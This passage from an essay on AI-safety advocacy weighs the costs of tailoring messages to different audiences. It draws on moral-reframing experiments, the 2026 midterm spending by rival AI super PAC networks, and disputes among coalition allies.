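Sanders and Casar had to settle some of these details to write a law. Their bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk, and lets a new cabinet secretary adjust that number every year. During the bill's pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that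 regulators would still have to decide when improvements across a broad range of abilities amount to superintelligence. The bill's ban on superintelligence would also be permanent, whereas the statement's prohibition could end once its two conditions were met, so Bannon or Moore could oppose the bill without contradicting the statement they signed.

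## What tailoring costs

The signers of the Statement on Superintelligence could each read it in their own way because its 30 words left out what they disagree about. A campaign that writes a separate letter for every audience states such differences in writing. It may commit itself to conflicting policies, a letter may reach people it wasn't written for, and allies may object to the reasons it gives. A tailored message probably gains a few points at most over a good general one, so even small drawbacks can cancel the benefit.

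### Reasons that lead to opposed policies

A campaign can give people different reasons for the same law without contradicting itself. It can tell parents that testing AI would protect their children and tell union members that testing would make companies answer for their products, because one person could believe both. Problems arise when a reason given to one audience also supports another policy that a different audience has been taught to oppose.

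A campaign for an AI testing law might tell conservatives that the law will help America stay ahead of China, and tell progressives that it is a first step toward a treaty that slows every country down. Both audiences could support the law without anyone noticing the conflict until a senator proposes the treaty. The campaign would then have to break its promise to one of them.

| Reason given to one audience | Reason given to another | Next proposal | Can the campaign satisfy both? |
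|---|---|---|---|
| Parents should know what a product may do to their children | Companies should pay for the damage they cause | Make companies liable for harm to children | Yes |
| America must stay ahead of China | No country can control these systems | A treaty that slows both countries | No |
| Companies could choose among private testers | Companies can't be trusted to pick their own judges | A government agency that does all the testing | No |

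Tailoring may first strain the people who deliver the message. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (2024), Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals who cared about the environment to imagine running a workshop for conservative neighbors. Participants could open with a message in liberal terms or a nearly identical one in conservative terms. The conservative version was chosen by 73% of them, mostly because they expected it to work. Those who rejected it tended to say they wanted to stay true to their own values.

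The participants also rated how sincere, content and comfortable with themselves each message made them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who chose the conservative version gave it 3.09 on average and the liberal version 3.27. The gap was larger among those who refused it, who gave the conservative version 3.17 and the liberal version 3.75. Feelings of dishonesty or disgust stayed near the bottom of the scale in both groups. The conservative version therefore caused some discomfort, but only a little, at least for people making the choice once in a hypothetical workshop.

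Some written comments are more worrying than the ratings. One participant picked the conservative message because "conservatives broadly do not care" about the suffering of poor communities. A speaker who thinks this of an audience may struggle to hide it. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla warn that listeners may dismiss a reframed message if they doubt the speaker respects the values in it.

Liberals seem more reluctant to share progressive messages framed in conservative moral language when other people are watching. Gamez-Djokic, Mooijman and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating ideological divides in digital spaces*, ran five online experiments on whether people would share a message for a cause they already supported. As Dolan (2026) reports in *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*, liberals were less willing to share a message for abortion rights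 when it appealed to purity and social order than when it appealed to autonomy and harm. They reacted similarly to a message against separating immigrant families, and there was some evidence that they were more reluctant on public social media than on an anonymous platform. Conservatives shared messages for their own causes about equally in either moral language.

In the last experiment, liberals who thought that such language would spread conservative values were less willing to share it. This is only a correlation, and most of the sharing was hypothetical. Even so, a safety campaign that relies on liberal volunteers to share its posts should expect them to share fewer of those written for conservatives.

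People who defend tailoring can reply that citizens always support laws for different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls argued that a free society depends on this, and he called the result an overlapping consensus. In his account, though, each group brings its own reasons, while a tailored campaign writes the reasons for them. The reply works best when whoever delivers the message believes the reason it gives, as a veteran might with an argument about loyalty.

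Campaigners can also avoid contradictions by writing down how they would respond to the next few proposals before they send any messages. If they would tell conservatives and progressives different things about a treaty, they need to choose one position and state it to both. For example, they might favor protecting the American lead until other countries accept inspections.

### When the other side sees the message

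Context collapse happens when a message meant for one audience reaches other audiences. It hurts a campaign if those audiences realize the message was written for someone else and then think less of the cause or the sender.

Experiments have tested part of this chain. In *Green and Good?*, appeals to values that readers didn't hold lowered only their ratings of the message. The study also found no evidence that appeals to values readers did hold made them angrier at people who cared less about the environment, or more inclined to avoid them. Hackenburg and Margetts found a larger drawback when GPT-4 had the wrong facts about its reader.

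In both experiments, each person saw a single message, so nobody learned that the sender had told other people something different. Learning this could do more damage, because it bears on the sender's honesty. Suppose a tailored letter raises support by 1 point more than a shared one, and readers who find out about the other letters become 5 points less supportive. Tailoring then loses support once more than one reader in five finds out. A campaign could estimate the 5-point drop by showing some people both letters, with its name on each, and others only the letter meant for them.

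In the 2026 midterms, two rival networks spent AI money on candidates from both parties through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and Public First wants stricter ones. Each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
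| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Best-known funders | Greg Brockman and his wife, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before officials had called two of Leading the Future's races. The names and funding come mainly from federal filings analyzed in Koltai's (2026) *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, which found that Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit that funds Public First's committees. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that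 Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, though a gift that covers a nonprofit's other bills can free the rest of the nonprofit's money for campaigns.

Koltai also compared the ads. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA," Trump's political movement. American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior." Public First's arms did much the same in Texas, where one supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the other the Democrat Colin Allred. None of the four ads mentioned AI.

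These ads went further than tailoring. Someone who tailors a message about AI still asks each audience to support the same position on AI, but the networks gave voters reasons unrelated to why the networks cared about the race.

Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's AI safety law, is the clearest example. Many voters in his Manhattan district were angry at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that deports immigrants, and one ad attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose technology helps ICE. But Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's backers, according to WTOP News' *Cómo están influyendo Palantir y el dinero de la IA* (2026). Bores answered that he had quit over the ICE contract, while the people now attacking him had profited from it.

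A voter in Utah would rarely see an ad aimed at Texas, but reporters and opponents can easily find the ads for both states. Google keeps a public archive of political ads, and super PACs must report their donors. The Tech Oversight Project, an industry critic, built a library of the committees' ads for *Elections 2026* (2026). But disclosure has gaps. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big had unlawfully hidden whom they were paying.

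Exposure seems to have helped the networks' targets at first. Bores was far from the front of his primary when Leading the Future singled him out, and the attack helped his campaign, according to Weigel's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025). In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia criticized AI super PAC money throughout his state Senate race and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). But Bores lost in June, even though Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

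Partisans also used one arm of a network to discredit the whole network. The right-wing activist Laura Loomer told her readers that money from a "woke AI giant" was funding candidates who wanted to remove Trump from office (Loomer, in *Anthropic Cash Fueling “Get-Trump” Candidates And Bankrolling Democrat Polling Machine*). Her article is partisan, but the imbalance she attacked is real. By my reading of the sums in Koltai's article, Public First's two funding bodies gave about $19.4 million to its Democratic arm and about $8.2 million to its Republican arm.

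By the autumn both networks had largely withdrawn from competitive races. Sledge calculates that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Campaign finance observers told him the networks had realized how unpopular AI was. A more ordinary explanation is that money buys more in a primary, where voters know less about the candidates. Leading the Future gave that reason itself, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

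We can't tell from the election results how much damage exposure did. Many of Leading the Future's winners held safe seats, and Democrats did well almost everywhere, which probably explains much of why Public First had more success with them than with Republicans. Critics mostly attacked where the money came from, and probably few voters compared the ads. A safety campaign that depends on a few large donors could face the same attack even if it sent everyone the same message.

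Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who founded Public First with the Republican Chris Stewart, has a reasonable defense of working with both parties. He told NOTUS that he wants candidates to be able to question AI without fearing that a rich opponent will destroy them. A Republican who supports AI rules still has to win over Republican voters, and an ad criticizing Trump would not help. This justifies having a separate arm for each party, but it doesn't explain why their ads leave out AI when most voters in both parties want stricter rules on it.

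Campaigns can reduce the harm from context collapse by writing one core text with several opening paragraphs. Every version would contain the same account of the danger, the same request and the same answer on China. The opening for a church might discuss responsibility for others, while the one for a business group might discuss who pays for damage. The campaign would then publish all the versions on one page, under its own name. Anyone who compares them will see that it chose its examples for its readers, as most people do when they talk to different friends. If staff would be embarrassed to see two openings side by side, they should rewrite one.

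### Allies who disagree about the reasons

A shared text can't remove disagreements between allies, because each organization keeps its own reasons. They can work together as long as they want the same thing, but tensions arise when a candidate or bill offers some of them what they want at the expense of the others.

In March 2026 Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, defeated the progressive Nida Allam in a Democratic primary with the help of more than $1.6 million from one of Public First's committees (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). A network that judges candidates on AI safety may have had good reasons for backing her, but progressives, who are among the strongest supporters of AI rules, saw an AI company's money help defeat one of their own. Loomer cited the same spending as proof that Anthropic was working against Trump, so the decision gave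 the movement's supporters on both the left and the right a grievance.

A separate group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, who lost. UA.News reports that the group intends to oppose candidates backed by the AI industry. Taken literally, that could include candidates whom Public First supports with Anthropic's help. Both groups want stronger safeguards, but Guardrails Alliance objects to the industry's influence in itself, while Public First accepts an AI company's money to get the rules it wants.

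Unions and child-protection advocates have had quieter disagreements with their allies. The AFL-CIO's technology institute had reservations about the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and objections over child safety helped defeat Senator Blackburn's compromise on the moratorium. That dispute probably got the coalition a better result than avoiding it would have, because the whole moratorium failed soon afterward.

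A coalition built with tailored messages could split over a bill that requires testing of the most powerful AI systems and, in exchange, blocks state AI laws. Safety campaigners who care most about catastrophe would get their main demand. Parents' groups could lose state rules on chatbots, and unions could lose state limits on automated hiring. Conservatives who defend the states' right to legislate would object on principle. If the safety campaigners accepted the deal, their former allies could say that the warnings about children and jobs had only been a way to recruit them.

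Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, because opponents don't have to agree on a replacement. Defenders of broad coalitions can cite the 99-to-1 vote against the moratorium, but the winning side didn't agree on much else. A coalition that wants a law could ask each member, before negotiations begin, which trades it would refuse, and promise not to accept those without consulting it. Each group should also argue for its own concerns. A safety group that talks mostly about chatbots and children because the subject is popular will find it harder to explain later why it settled for something else.

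### Moral arguments can harden opinion

Moral arguments can also make supporters less willing to compromise. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, ran three experiments with 4,756 American adults in total. Participants read about a technology, either crime surveillance or software that helps companies choose whom to hire. Some read only a neutral description. Others also read a moral argument against the technology, based on harm, liberty or fairness, or a practical argument that it was costly and inefficient.

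The moral and practical arguments reduced support for the technology by similar amounts, so a campaign could have left morality out without losing persuasive power. But the moral arguments made people more likely to say that their view was a matter of fundamental right and wrong, while the practical ones made them slightly less likely to. People who read the moral arguments also reported more anger and disgust, which may partly explain their shift.

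In the third experiment, participants played a game for real money with a partner who, they were told, held the opposite view of hiring software. The two chose separately from six policies, ranging from full use of the software to none, and earned money only if they chose the same one. The closer that policy was to the partner's view, the larger the partner's share. People who had read the moral argument offered their partner less than those who had read only the description. The difference was small, about 0.16 standard deviations, which would put the average person in the moral group at roughly the 44th percentile of the other group. The moral group also more strongly supported a politician who refused to bargain.

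The evidence against moral arguments is less clear than the paper's title suggests. In the game, the gap between the moral and practical groups was only about 0.1 standard deviations, too small to detect reliably with around 340 people in each group. The researchers also measured these effects right after people read the message, so nobody knows whether they last.

These experiments are closer to AI safety than most research on moral reframing, because they tested arguments against new technologies that few people had strong views about. If a campaign persuades people that releasing untested AI is evil, they may reject a testing law as too weak and demand a ban.

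Campaigners could reply that they need moral conviction. AI ranks low among the issues that decide people's votes, and Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite research that people with moral convictions take part in politics more. Conviction probably does more good than harm while a campaign is trying to get a bill onto the agenda. Once legislators are bargaining over the details, practical arguments about what break-ins cost and how little testing would delay a release make it easier for supporters to accept an imperfect law.
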